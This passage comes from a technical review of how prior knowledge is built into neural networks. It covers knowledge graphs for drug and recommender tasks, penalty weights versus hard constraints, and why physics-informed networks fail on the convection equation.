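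Passigan, Zhu and Ning (2025), in *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, used this approach to predict the activity of 978 genes in a given type of cell after treatment with a drug. The graph was an extended version of PrimeKG. The test drugs had core chemical structures that didn't appear in the training data. On the 50 genes with the largest expression values, the predictions had a correlation of 0.708 with the measurements, compared with 0.683 for a network without the graph. When the researchers instead divided the drugs at random, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.694 with the graph and about 0.69 without it, probably because most test drugs then had close relatives in the training data.

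The gain of 0.025 is less certain than it looks. The researchers kept the version of each network that scored best on the test set, which tends to inflate scores, and they split the drugs by structure only once.

### How graphs mislead training

A knowledge graph usually contains only true facts, but training an embedding also requires false ones. The common method is to replace one entity in a true triple with a random one and assume that the result is false if the graph doesn't contain it. For example, this may turn "drug A treats disease B" into "drug A treats disease C". If drug A does treat disease C but nobody has recorded it, training lowers the score of a true fact, the kind drug researchers hope to find. The usual test, which ranks candidate facts by score, has the same flaw because it counts an unrecorded true fact near the top as a mistake.

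Missing facts do more damage when the graph is used as a strict rule. *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. One method used the graph to forbid picking up or opening any object that the graph didn't mark as suitable. With all three essential facts present, the method never blocked a necessary action. When the program acted at random with one fact missing, the method blocked 29% of the chances to pick up the key or open the door, and with two missing it blocked 53%.

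Links can also join items that should have different outputs. A smoothness penalty assumes that linked items are alike, but a link may record any kind of relation. If one gene suppresses another, for example, switching off the first may have the opposite effect to switching off the second. Fawkes and colleagues improved the neighbour average by training a language model to add and remove neighbours, rewarding it for better predictions. Averaging over the edited neighbourhoods matched TxPert's performance. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports that methods with graphs predicted better than those without on two cell lines, but warns that dense, fixed graphs can spread noise from gene to gene.

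Well-studied entities have more links, partly because more people have looked for them. A gene with 500 links contributes 500 terms to the smoothness penalty, while a little-studied gene may contribute only two. Dividing by the number of links evens out the genes' influence but doesn't supply the missing facts. In the study by Fawkes and colleagues, the genes with the worst predictions generally had fewer neighbours in the training data. Having fewer neighbours was not the main cause, though, since switching off these genes also had weaker effects, which are harder to tell apart from noise.

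Finally, a graph can leak the answers to the test. The WN18 dataset contains both "is a kind of" and its inverse, "has the kind". If "a cat is a kind of feline" is in the training data and "feline has the kind cat" is in the test data, a model only has to reverse a known fact. In 2018, Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple program that did this matched the best embeddings on WN18, so high scores on it are poor evidence that a model can discover new facts. They released WN18RR, a version without the inverse relations.

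### Replacing the real graph with a random one

If a model improves because of the facts in a graph, scrambling the graph's links should remove the improvement. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 15 published networks that use databases of biological pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. Most predict the type or course of a cancer. In many, a neuron stands for a pathway and receives input only from the genes in it. The researchers assigned genes to pathways at random, kept the number of connections the same, and trained each version 20 times.

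The real pathways gave no significant advantage in any of the 15 networks, and the random version did slightly better in three. P-NET, for example, scored 0.899 with real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores varied enough between runs to hide a small benefit, but not a large one.

Caranzano and colleagues attribute the success of these networks to sparsity. Pathways typically remove 97% to 99% of the possible connections, which leaves fewer weights to overfit. Selecting connections at random has the same effect. The random networks also seemed just as good at identifying disease genes. In one network, 21 of the 100 most important features had known links to tumours with the real pathways, compared with 20 with the random ones.

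Recommender systems gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues replaced the entities and relations in a growing share of the graph's facts with random ones. Only one of the ten systems, KGIN, got steadily worse on all four datasets. The others kept between 87% and 102% of their original MRR, even when every fact was random. In another test, they replaced the graph with the training data's own record of which users had liked which items. On the Amazon books data, eight of the ten systems improved. But KGRec fell from 0.672 to 0.533 on MovieLens, so some systems do use the graph.

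In two other studies, shuffling the links removed most or all of the gain. The drug results below are correlations. The grid-world results measure how quickly the program learned, averaged over 30 random starts. "Extra reward" means a bonus for progress that the graph describes, such as holding the key.

| Experiment | Real graph | Shuffled graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects, message passing | 0.708 | 0.537 | 0.683 |
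| Grid world, forbidden actions | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Grid world, extra reward | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The last column is needed to interpret the drug result. Shuffling the graph lowered the correlation by 0.171, but the real graph had raised it by only 0.025 over using no graph. Message passing through a shuffled graph mixes a drug's vector with those of unrelated entities, so it can give much worse results than using no graph. A comparison with only a shuffled graph would therefore have greatly overstated the real graph's value.

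The grid-world gains are much larger, but Syed built that graph to contain exactly the facts the task required. With the extra reward, the program learned faster when the graph contained more of these facts. When Syed replaced them with false ones, the program learned about as quickly as with no graph. The same methods brought no gain on a real medical problem, sepsis treatment, with a graph drawn from a large medical vocabulary.

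A graph should help most when it contains relevant facts that the training data lack. The drug experiment fits this explanation, since the graph helped only with unfamiliar chemical structures. The recommender study fits it less well, because deleting or randomising facts often did no harm even for new users with few ratings, who should benefit most from a graph.

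## Choosing between a penalty and a built-in constraint, and setting the weight

Every penalty, whether for an equation, a logic rule or a graph, needs a weight $\lambda$. Suppose a sensor gives a quantity $y$ the value 3, but a law requires it to be 2. With a squared penalty, the loss is

$$(y-3)^2 + \lambda\,(y-2)^2$$

and its slope is zero at

$$y = 2 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The result is 2.5 for $\lambda = 1$, 2.1 for $\lambda = 9$ and 2.001 for $\lambda = 999$. It never reaches 2, so a squared penalty with a finite weight always leaves some violation when the data disagree with the law.

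If the law instead only sets an upper bound of 2, the penalty is $\lambda \max(0, y-2)$, and the total loss is smallest at exactly $y = 2$ for any $\lambda$ of 2 or more.

### Why a huge weight makes training slow

Take two outputs, $a$ and $b$, with measured values of 3 and 1, and a law that requires them to be equal:

$$(a-3)^2 + (b-1)^2 + \lambda\,(a-b)^2$$

The penalty depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so a large $\lambda$ makes the loss steep in that direction but doesn't change its steepness in the direction where both outputs rise equally. The two curvatures are $2 + 4\lambda$ and 2. Gradient descent uses the same step size in both directions. The steps must be short to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, which makes progress slow in the other. With the best fixed step size, getting 100 times closer to the minimum takes 7 steps for $\lambda = 1$ and about 4,600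 for $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned. Optimisers that estimate the curvature work better, until rounding errors limit them too.

A differential equation can cause the same trouble even when every weight is 1. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, trained a PINN on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency. The largest curvature of the equation's loss term was about 100,000. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, or about 0.00002 here.

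### Ways to build the knowledge in

A built-in constraint avoids the weight altogether. For boundary and initial conditions, the usual method is a trial function, a formula that meets the conditions whatever the network returns. Take a rod of length 1 with both ends at 0 °C and a known starting temperature $h(x)$. If $N(x,t)$ is the network's output, let the predicted temperature be

$$\hat u(x,t) = h(x) + t\,x(1-x)\,N(x,t)$$

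The second term is zero at the start and at both ends, so the loss needs only the residual and any measurements. For an irregular shape, the factor $x(1-x)$ becomes a function that is zero on the boundary and positive inside. In 2022, N. Sukumar and Ankit Srivastava built such functions from the distance to the boundary.

Another method is to define one quantity from another. In a two-dimensional flow of water, the velocity components $v_x$ and $v_y$ must satisfy $\partial v_x/\partial x + \partial v_y/\partial y = 0$, because water is nearly incompressible. If the network returns a single function $\psi$ and the computer sets

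$$v_x = \frac{\partial \psi}{\partial y}, \qquad v_y = -\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x}$$

then the two terms cancel for every possible $\psi$. The same approach works for simpler rules. An exponential makes an output positive, and a lake model can predict the density at the surface plus a non-negative increase for each deeper level.

A projection, applied as a last step, moves the output to the nearest point that obeys the law. Suppose a network predicts shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. The projection subtracts about 0.033 from each. If the true shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, this reduces the total squared error by two-thirds but makes the first share, which was right, slightly wrong. If a law is linear and holds, projection never increases the total squared error, though it can increase the error of a single output.

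*HardNet* (2024) uses a final layer to enforce linear inequalities that may change with the input. A network with this layer can provably still approximate any function that obeys the inequalities, though gradient descent may fail to find such an approximation. In one experiment, the network obeyed the inequalities from the start of training and on out-of-distribution data, while the baselines violated them throughout training.

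Logic rules can also go into a final layer. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 0.8 and "animal" a score of 0.6, although every cat is an animal. A layer that raises the "animal" score to the larger of the two makes the answers consistent at any cut-off. CCN+, a framework by Eleonora Giunchiglia and colleagues, extends this idea to any rule made from "and", "or" and "not". But such a layer doesn't prevent the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe.

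### Conservation laws in a climate model

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) compares neural networks with a built-in constraint, a penalty, and no constraint. The networks predict how clouds and rising air move heat and water within a column of air, because climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to resolve individual clouds. They were trained on 42 million examples from a simulated planet covered by ocean.

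Four conservation laws applied, for energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation. Small violations matter because they can accumulate over decades of simulated climate and exceed the effect of greenhouse gases.

In the built-in version, the network predicted all but four of its more than 200 outputs, and the laws determined the other four. For example, the sunlight absorbed at the surface is the sunlight entering at the top minus what the air absorbs on the way down. In the penalised version, the violation had weight $\alpha$ and the prediction error had weight $1-\alpha$, so $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

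| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Network, penalty with $\alpha = 0.01$ | 151 | 38 |
| Network, penalty with $\alpha = 0.99$ | 380 | 3 |
| Network, built-in laws | 152 | below 0.00000001 |

The unconstrained network violated the laws more than linear regression did. Even the heaviest penalty in the table left some violation, and it made the predictions worse than those of linear regression. Building the laws into the network removed the violation almost completely and increased the error by only about 2%.

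However, the outputs calculated as remainders absorbed the errors of all the others. When Beucler and colleagues moved the remainder to a different height in the atmosphere, the extra error moved with it. Doubling the weight of these outputs in the loss reduced the extra error but slightly increased the total error.

The laws also worked better when applied during training than as a correction afterwards. In one comparison, the squared error of a remainder was 44 when the network trained with the laws in place and 240 when the researchers calculated the remainder only after training, though the total errors differed by less than 3%.

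The built-in laws improved predictions of the total heating that appears in the energy law, but not of its individual parts. Obeying the laws also did not guarantee good predictions for a warmer climate. Consistency with a conservation law is therefore a separate benefit from accuracy, and hydrologists have found something similar in river models that conserve mass.

### Enforcing constraints through the training procedure

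When a network's structure can't easily guarantee a law, researchers can try to enforce it during training. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) tried this in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* with a network that locates 17 joints of a walking person in three dimensions from a single photograph. The dataset contained 162,008 images. Six constraints required the left and right sides of the body to match, for instance in forearm length.

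At every step, the method approximated the constraints with linear equations and solved them together with the usual update of the weights. The researchers showed that this was feasible even with millions of unknowns. But an ordinary penalty with the Adam optimiser gave slightly better results. The constrained methods were also 10 to 100 times slower, and they didn't satisfy the constraints perfectly even on the training images.

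Márquez-Neila and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. There were too many images to enforce every constraint at once, so each step used a small sample and could undo the progress made on earlier samples. The linear equations were also nearly redundant and slightly incompatible. For example, the lines $y = 0$ and $y = 0.1 + 0.001x$ are close together near $x = 0$ but cross only at $x = -100$, so a method that must satisfy both equations makes a very large jump. A method that used a penalty would instead stop at a point between the lines.

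These limits apply to this training procedure, and a built-in constraint can avoid them. A network that predicted each bone length once and used it on both sides of the body would produce equal left and right bone lengths for every image.

### When the lower residual belongs to the wrong network

A penalty also makes it harder to compare networks. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, trained matched pairs of networks that differed only in how they treated an identity, a relation that holds by definition. In one problem, a one-dimensional flow, the unknowns are $u$ and its slope $v$, and the equation is

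$$\nu v' - uv + s(x) = 0, \qquad v = u'$$

where $\nu$ is the viscosity and $s$ is a driving force. One network returned $u$ and $v$ separately, with a penalty of weight 0.001 if $v$ differed from $u'$. Its partner returned only $u$, and the computer calculated $v$ from it.

In 53 of 64 pairs, across two equations, the penalised network had the lower equation residual but broke the identity, while the other network passed every check. Choosing by the residual alone would have meant picking the network whose $u$ and $v$ were inconsistent with each other. The same thing happened in 46 of 48 pairs in a second experiment with six kinds of network, including neural operators.

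The arithmetic at the start of this section shows why. Let $(y-3)^2$ stand for the equation residual and $y = 2$ for the identity. A solver with the identity built in has a residual of 1. With a penalty of weight 0.001, the minimum is at $y = 2.999$, where the residual is only 0.000001 but the identity fails by almost 1. The penalised network can represent more functions, so its best possible residual is never higher than that of the network with the identity built in. A perfect solution would satisfy both conditions, but a trained network only approximates one.

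The effect should shrink as the weight grows, and 0.001 is very small. In a third problem, fluid flow in a disk, Musah raised the weight to 1. The identity still failed the check, though by a margin several hundred times smaller, and the equation residual rose more than tenfold. No one has determined the weight at which comparing residuals becomes safe.

Musah proposes a set of checks on points that the training didn't use. Only networks that pass all of them may compete on the residual:

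- The identity holds to within a small tolerance.
- The boundary values are correct to within a small tolerance.
- A certain integral is close to zero. In the disk, the flow only moves rotation from place to place, so the total change from this movement must cancel out.
- The solution isn't trivial, such as a fluid that hardly moves.

These checks can't detect a structure that the researcher introduced by accident. To show this, Musah added a term that drew the rotation towards four chosen places, and the resulting flow passed every check. Musah then removed the driving force from the equation and trained the network again. A fluid without a driving force should come to rest, yet nearly all the structure remained, so it must have come from the added term. This source-removal test requires one more training run and works for any model that assumes something about what the answer looks like.

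The study is a single-author preprint, and some of its smaller figures disagree. For example, the counts for the four network variants add up to 43 instead of 53. The two pooled counts are consistent with the tables for each equation and each kind of network, but they are based on the checks rather than on distance from the true solution.

### Searching for the weight

The simplest way to set $\lambda$ is to try several values, often spaced by factors of ten, and compare the errors on data held back from training. When there are few measurements, cross-validation makes better use of them. *Fundamentals of Regression* (Mendez, 2024) describes splitting 1,000 measurements into ten equal groups. Each run trains on nine groups and tests on the remaining one, so that each group is tested on once. Comparing five values of $\lambda$ this way would take 50 training runs.

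Tuning the weight on prediction error alone may give a value close to zero. This happened in the climate study, where the best value of $\alpha$ was 0.0004 and the error was still slightly higher than with no penalty. When the law matters for its own sake, someone has to decide how much violation is acceptable and choose the most accurate network within that limit.

A penalty doesn't let us set that limit directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a network that needed half its weights to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, and a value that works for one network or task rarely transfers to another. They also worry about accountability, since lowering $\lambda$ relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning.

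Ramirez and colleagues also show that some penalties fail at every weight. Suppose we want the smallest value of $\cos x$ between 0° and 90°, but $\sin x$ can't exceed 0.5. The answer is 30°. If we minimise $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ instead, we get 90° for $\lambda$ below 1 and 0° for $\lambda$ above 1, but never 30°. This penalty applies to all of $\sin x$, including the permitted part. If we penalise only the excess, with $\lambda \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$, any weight above 1.74 gives exactly 30°. They exempt this second kind of penalty from their criticism, though its weight still has to be tuned.

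### Balancing the gradients

PINNs often have several loss weights, and searching every combination takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues proposed setting the weights during training. In their Helmholtz example, the gradients of the boundary term were much smaller than those of the equation term, so the network learned to satisfy the equation but not the boundary values.

Their method keeps the weight of the equation term at 1. For the boundary term, it divides the largest entry in the equation's gradient by the average size of the entries in the boundary gradient:

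$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\max |\nabla L_{\text{equation}}|}{\text{mean}\, |\nabla L_{\text{boundary}}|}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.1\,\lambda_{\text{old}} + 0.9\,\hat\lambda$$

Averaging with the old value smooths out random fluctuations. For example, a network with three weights might have an equation gradient of (8, −2, 1) and a boundary gradient of (0.1, −0.3, 0.2). The largest entry in the equation gradient is 8 and the average size of the entries in the boundary gradient is 0.2, so $\hat\lambda = 8/0.2 = 40$. If $\lambda$ was 1, it becomes $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 40 = 36.1$. The boundary term now contributes about (3.6, −10.8, 7.2) to the update, which is similar in size to the equation's contribution.

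On the Helmholtz problem, this reduced the relative error from over 15% to about 1.3%.

The ratio becomes unstable when a term is almost satisfied. If the average boundary gradient falls to 0.001 while the largest equation gradient stays at 8, then $\hat\lambda$ is 8,000. Scaling up a term this way can make training overshoot repeatedly (*Multi-Objective Loss Balancing for Physics-Informed Deep Learning*, 2021) or make the optimiser diverge (*Physics and Equality Constrained Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021).

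The latest comparison, *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026), supports balancing, but not for every equation. It tested five approaches on nine differential equations, with ten random starts each and a modern optimiser. A later version of the method, which compares the overall lengths of the gradients, had the lowest typical error on five equations, and fixed weights were best on three. Two other adaptive methods sometimes failed completely, SoftAdapt on two equations and GradNorm-MTL on one. Fixed weights are therefore a sensible baseline for any new scheme. The tests covered only forward problems, where the equation and the boundary values agree, so they don't show which method is best for noisy measurements.

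### Updates that avoid conflict

Balancing changes the lengths of the gradients, but they can still point in opposing directions. Suppose the gradient of the data loss is (1, 0) and that of the penalty is (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), and a small gradient descent step using this sum lowers the penalty but raises the data loss.

In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The two gradients become (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), which sum to (0.2, 1.4). A small step based on this sum lowers both losses. ConFIG, a 2024 method for PINNs by Qiang Liu, Mengyu Chu and Nils Thuerey, instead uses a direction that makes the same angle with every gradient.

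These methods suit problems in which one solution can satisfy every term, but they don't help choose a compromise when none can. In the first example of this section, the data favour $y = 3$ and the law requires $y = 2$. Between these values, any step makes one term worse, so a conflict-free method that starts at 2.8 stays there.

### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An augmented Lagrangian method can enforce a law almost exactly without a huge $\lambda$. It adds a term with a multiplier $m$, which the computer adjusts during training:

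$$(y-3)^2 + m\,(y-2) + \lambda\,(y-2)^2$$

The method starts with $m = 0$ and minimises this loss. It then adds $2\lambda(y-2)$ to $m$ and repeats the process. With $\lambda = 9$, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Multiplier $m$ | Result $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.001 |

A plain penalty would need $\lambda = 999$ for the same accuracy. The multiplier approaches 2, which is the rate at which the data loss would fall if the law allowed $y$ to rise slightly. An unusually large multiplier is therefore a sign that the data and the law disagree.

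For a network, each round consists of many training steps, so the method needs a rule for when to end a round. *Boundary condition enforcement with PINNs* (2025) found that this stopping rule mattered more than any other setting. Many versions of the method also increase $\lambda$ during training, and the version in *Conditionally adaptive augmented Lagrangian method for physics-informed learning* (2025) does so only when a test during training calls for it. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) warns that with a fixed amount of computing time, the method may satisfy the constraints but fit the data poorly.

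A simpler version leaves out the squared term and raises the multiplier whenever the violation exceeds a stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The average came out at 70% over a wide range of step sizes for the multiplier, but not with any of the fixed weights they tried.

All these methods act only during training, as an ordinary penalty does. They also enforce a false law as firmly as a true one, whereas with a moderate penalty the data still have some influence on the model.

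### Which choice suits which case

Many projects need more than one of these methods, for example a PINN with built-in boundary values and a penalty for the equation.

| Case | Suitable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact boundary values, bounds or identities with a simple formula | Trial function, or one quantity defined from another | The formula may make the network harder to train |
| Exact conservation law that links several outputs | Remainder or projection, in place during training | Extra error in some outputs |
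| Logic rule that the outputs must never break | Logic layer | Consistent but wrong answers |
| Differential equation with reliable boundary values | Penalty with balanced gradients, compared with fixed weights | A low residual can hide a broken condition |
| Exact requirement that is hard to build in, or a stated limit on violations | Augmented Lagrangian or multiplier method | Sensitive stopping rules, and violations on new inputs |
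| Approximate law or unreliable measurements | Penalty, with $\lambda$ chosen on held-back data | A weight near zero if prediction error is the only criterion |

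## Recognising a physics-trained network that has settled on a wrong solution

A network trained on a differential equation can reach a low loss and still be wrong almost everywhere. The standard example is the convection equation, in which a pattern moves at speed $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x,0) = \sin x$$

Space is a loop of length $2\pi$, and time runs from 0 to 1. The solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$, a sine wave that travels round the loop about eight times at $\beta = 50$, a common test setting. Because we know the exact solution, we can measure a network's true error. The relative error is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared size of the solution, so an output of zero everywhere has a relative error of 100%.

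### A false solution with zero loss

Zero satisfies the convection equation and matches at the two ends of the loop. It only breaks the initial condition, where its loss is the average of $\sin^2 x$, or 0.5. A network can do better by starting with the right wave and then letting it fade:

$$\hat u(x,t) = g(t)\,\sin(x - \beta t)$$

Here $g$ falls from 1 to 0. The moving wave satisfies the equation, so the residual is just $g'(t)\sin(x - \beta t)$. Suppose the collocation points form a grid whose rows are a time $\Delta$ apart, with the first row at $t = 0$. Let the whole fall happen between the first two rows:

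$$g(t) = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2\Delta}\right) \text{ for } t \le \Delta, \qquad g(t) = 0 \text{ afterwards}$$

This curve is flat at $t = 0$ and at $t = \Delta$, so the residual is exactly zero at every collocation point. The initial and boundary terms are also zero, so the total loss is zero. On a 20-by-20 grid, where $\Delta$ is 1/19, the relative error is 98%.

Between the first two rows, however, the residual reaches $\pi/(2\Delta) \approx 30$, and its mean square over the whole region is $\pi^2/(16\Delta) \approx 11.7$. About one in twenty randomly chosen points would land in this gap, so testing a few thousand fresh points would expose the false solution.

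For this equation, a small residual everywhere guarantees a small error. Along the wave's path, the error changes at a rate equal to the residual, so a residual that never exceeds 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to the error by $t = 1$. Any mismatch where the ends of the loop meet adds to the error each time the wave crosses that point. The guarantee is weaker for equations that amplify small disturbances.

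A denser grid makes the false solution harder to reach. With 101 rows, the network's output would have to drop from the full wave to zero in a hundredth of the time range, and the network would need larger weights to represent such a steep drop.

Trained networks produce messier versions of this solution, and researchers disagree about why.

### A difficult loss landscape

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) made the convection problem a standard test. They trained a network with four layers of 50 neurons, using at least ten random starts for each value of $\beta$. The network did well when $\beta$ was small, but its error climbed towards 100% when $\beta$ rose above 10. Tuning the knowledge weight $\lambda$ changed the error without solving the problem.

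They blamed the loss landscape, the surface that the loss forms over all possible values of the weights. They moved each trained network's weights in the two directions of greatest curvature and plotted the loss. The surface was smooth at $\beta = 1$ and became irregular as $\beta$ rose. The optimiser seemed stuck in a local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at any point nearby but not the lowest overall.

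The same network could represent the right answer. Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed this by training it first with a small $\beta$, then using the resulting weights as the starting point for training with a larger $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Error, trained directly | Error, trained gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

Another approach is to split the time range into short segments and use the prediction at the end of each segment as the initial condition for the next. On a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that reacts as it spreads, this reduced errors from 51–96% to 1–3% with the same total number of collocation points.

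These experiments rule out a lack of capacity. They are weaker evidence for the local minimum, since a good starting point should help regardless of why training fails. The plots also show only two-dimensional slices of a space with thousands of dimensions. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found surfaces that looked smooth and convex near the solution. But they studied a one-dimensional equilibrium problem and a stretched elastic sheet, with the boundary conditions built in, so their result doesn't show what happens with convection.

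### Stopping too soon

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that the optimiser isn't trapped. They trained a plain network on the convection equation from 2,000 random starts, and every run failed. If the true solution lay in a separate basin of the loss landscape, at least a few starts should have landed in it.

Next they took a failed run in which the optimiser had reported that it was finished, switched from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, and trained for another 2,000 steps. The loss fell only slightly, while the error dropped steeply. The loss never had to rise first, which it would have done if the network had needed to climb out of a local minimum.

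They attribute this to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, and a weight near 10 can change only in steps of about 0.000001. L-BFGS, the usual optimiser for PINNs, estimates curvature from recent gradients and stops when successive changes fall below a standard threshold of $10^{-7}$. This is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next 32-bit number, so training ends when the remaining steps are too small to record. In 64-bit arithmetic, that gap is about $2 \times 10^{-16}$.

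Xu and colleagues also found that successful runs went through a period when the loss was close to zero but the error was still large. A larger $\beta$ makes this period longer, which would explain why harder problems fail more often.

*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) tested the claim with an analysis plan registered before the main experiments. A run counted as a success if its error was below 5%. At $\beta = 50$, a plain network succeeded from none of five random starts in 32-bit arithmetic and from one of five in 64-bit.

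That count understates the change. The 32-bit errors ranged from 80% to 101%, while the 64-bit errors were 4.5%, 5.2%, 7.7%, 8.0% and 73.8%. With a threshold of 10%, four of the five 64-bit runs would have succeeded. The same thing happened with a reaction equation, in which a quantity grows until it levels off. All five 64-bit errors were between 4% and 7%, but only one was below 5%.

A separate set of runs is harder to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' account. In these runs, the software called L-BFGS 1,000 times in short bursts, and the median error for convection was about 100% in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Tightening the stopping threshold from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ reduced the error to 72% in 32-bit and 31% in 64-bit, but the 64-bit running time rose from two minutes to 43. Higher precision may therefore do little if the stopping rule still ends each burst early.

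Using 32-bit arithmetic doesn't always prevent an accurate solution, either. In *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026) sped up the Gauss–Newton method that Google DeepMind's researchers had used to find singularities. Their version solved Burgers' equation, a simple model of a flow that forms a steep front, in 32-bit arithmetic with a relative error of 0.00005% in under ten seconds. They didn't test it on the convection problem, but the result suggests that the trouble comes from combining low precision with a particular optimiser.

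### Fitting only the collocation points

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, looked at the residual between the collocation points, as in the fading-wave example. They trained a network on the convection equation with $\beta = 50$, using a grid of 400 points, and calculated a test loss at 10,000 random points. The training loss fell smoothly while the test loss stayed high. Where the residual was large, it dipped sharply at the collocation points and rose again between them.

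The training loss in this run only fell to about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an output of zero everywhere. The fit is therefore imperfect, and overfitting may not account for all of the error. The dips at the collocation points are still strong evidence of overfitting, because stopping training early would not explain why they occur there.

Their experiment on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string, is more decisive. Xu and colleagues had solved this equation in 64-bit arithmetic with 10,201 collocation points. Andersen and Matsubara kept the 64-bit arithmetic but used only 144 points, and the network failed. It succeeded on the same 144 points once they added a penalty on the slope of the residual.

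The fading wave shows why a slope penalty works. Its residual is zero at the collocation points but changes very fast there. On the 20-by-20 grid, the slope at the first row is as large as $\pi^2/(2\Delta^2) \approx 1{,}800$. If both the residual and its slope are small at the collocation points, the residual also stays small nearby. The DeepMind team penalised the residual's derivatives for a similar reason.

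An ordinary penalty on large weights also solved the convection problem, though it took more steps and left a higher test loss. Both penalties worked in 32-bit arithmetic, so higher precision isn't strictly necessary at $\beta = 50$. It does help, as these relative errors show:

| Equation | 32-bit, plain | 64-bit, plain | 64-bit, slope penalty | Points with slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 76% | 0.7% | 0.0005% | 800 |
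| Reaction | 98% | 5.0% | 0.003% | 456 |
| Wave | 28% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 4,396 |

The results without a penalty come from Xu and colleagues, who used more than 10,000 points for each equation. Andersen and Matsubara trained for up to a million steps with a different network and software, so the penalty may not account for all of the last improvement. The slope penalty roughly doubles the computation per point but requires far fewer points.

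Training on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes two materials separating with a sharp boundary between them, failed in another way. In 32-bit arithmetic, the training and test losses both stayed high. Switching to 64-bit fixed this without any penalty, as we would expect if the optimiser had stalled. Late in the 64-bit run, however, the test loss started to rise, so the network began to overfit after learning the solution.

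Overfitting was already a theoretical possibility. He and Yuan cite a proof from *Sub-Sequential Physics-Informed Learning with State Space Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that, for any finite set of collocation points, infinitely many functions have a residual of zero at those points and a non-zero residual almost everywhere else. The ridge penalty that Doumèche, Biau and Boyer studied can prevent overfitting if it shrinks slowly enough as the number of points grows.

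### Where the explanations conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the number of collocation points. Xu and colleagues used a dense grid, on which a false solution has to be extremely steep. The solution with the lowest loss is then probably close to the true one, and further training moves the network towards it. On a sparse grid, a false solution can have the lowest loss, so a better optimiser may only reach it faster.

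Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, mapped these failures by varying $\beta$ and the number of collocation points. With a small $\beta$ and many points, both the training loss and the test error were low. With a large $\beta$, both were usually high, the failure Krishnapriyan and colleagues described. With few points, the training loss was low but the test error was high, as in Andersen and Matsubara's experiments. The same pattern appeared for reaction, wave and reaction–diffusion equations.

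With an ordinary penalty, training began to fail at a $\beta$ of about 25. Gradual training and an augmented Lagrangian method each raised this limit to about 50. At $\beta = 30$, gradual training gave accurate solutions with 1,000 points, while the augmented Lagrangian needed at least 5,000. No method eliminated overfitting when there were few points.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust pictures of the loss landscape. In some of their runs, the surface became more sharply curved as the loss approached zero, and in others it looked flat while the loss was still high.

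Some of the claims contradict one another. The run that Xu and colleagues rescued can't have been in a closed-off local minimum, because the loss kept falling when training continued from there. Their claim that low precision is the core cause of these failures is too strong, since Andersen and Matsubara solved the convection problem in 32-bit arithmetic and produced a failure in 64-bit. Andersen and Matsubara's title is also too broad, because their own Allen–Cahn run stalled without overfitting.

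Webb and colleagues say that overfitting is not a genuine concern for PINNs, because a computer can evaluate the residual anywhere. That is reasonable for their method, which samples points very densely, but it doesn't hold for a small fixed grid.

### Information that doesn't reach the interior

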